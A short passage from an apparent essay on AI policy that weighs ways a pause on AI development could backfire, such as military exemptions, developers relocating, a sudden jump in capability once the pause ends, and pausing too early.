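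A delay could also backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended. People might also pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. For anyone who thinks human-level AI is a century away, this last risk is a strong argument against pausing now, but not against paying a few researchers to plan a later pause.
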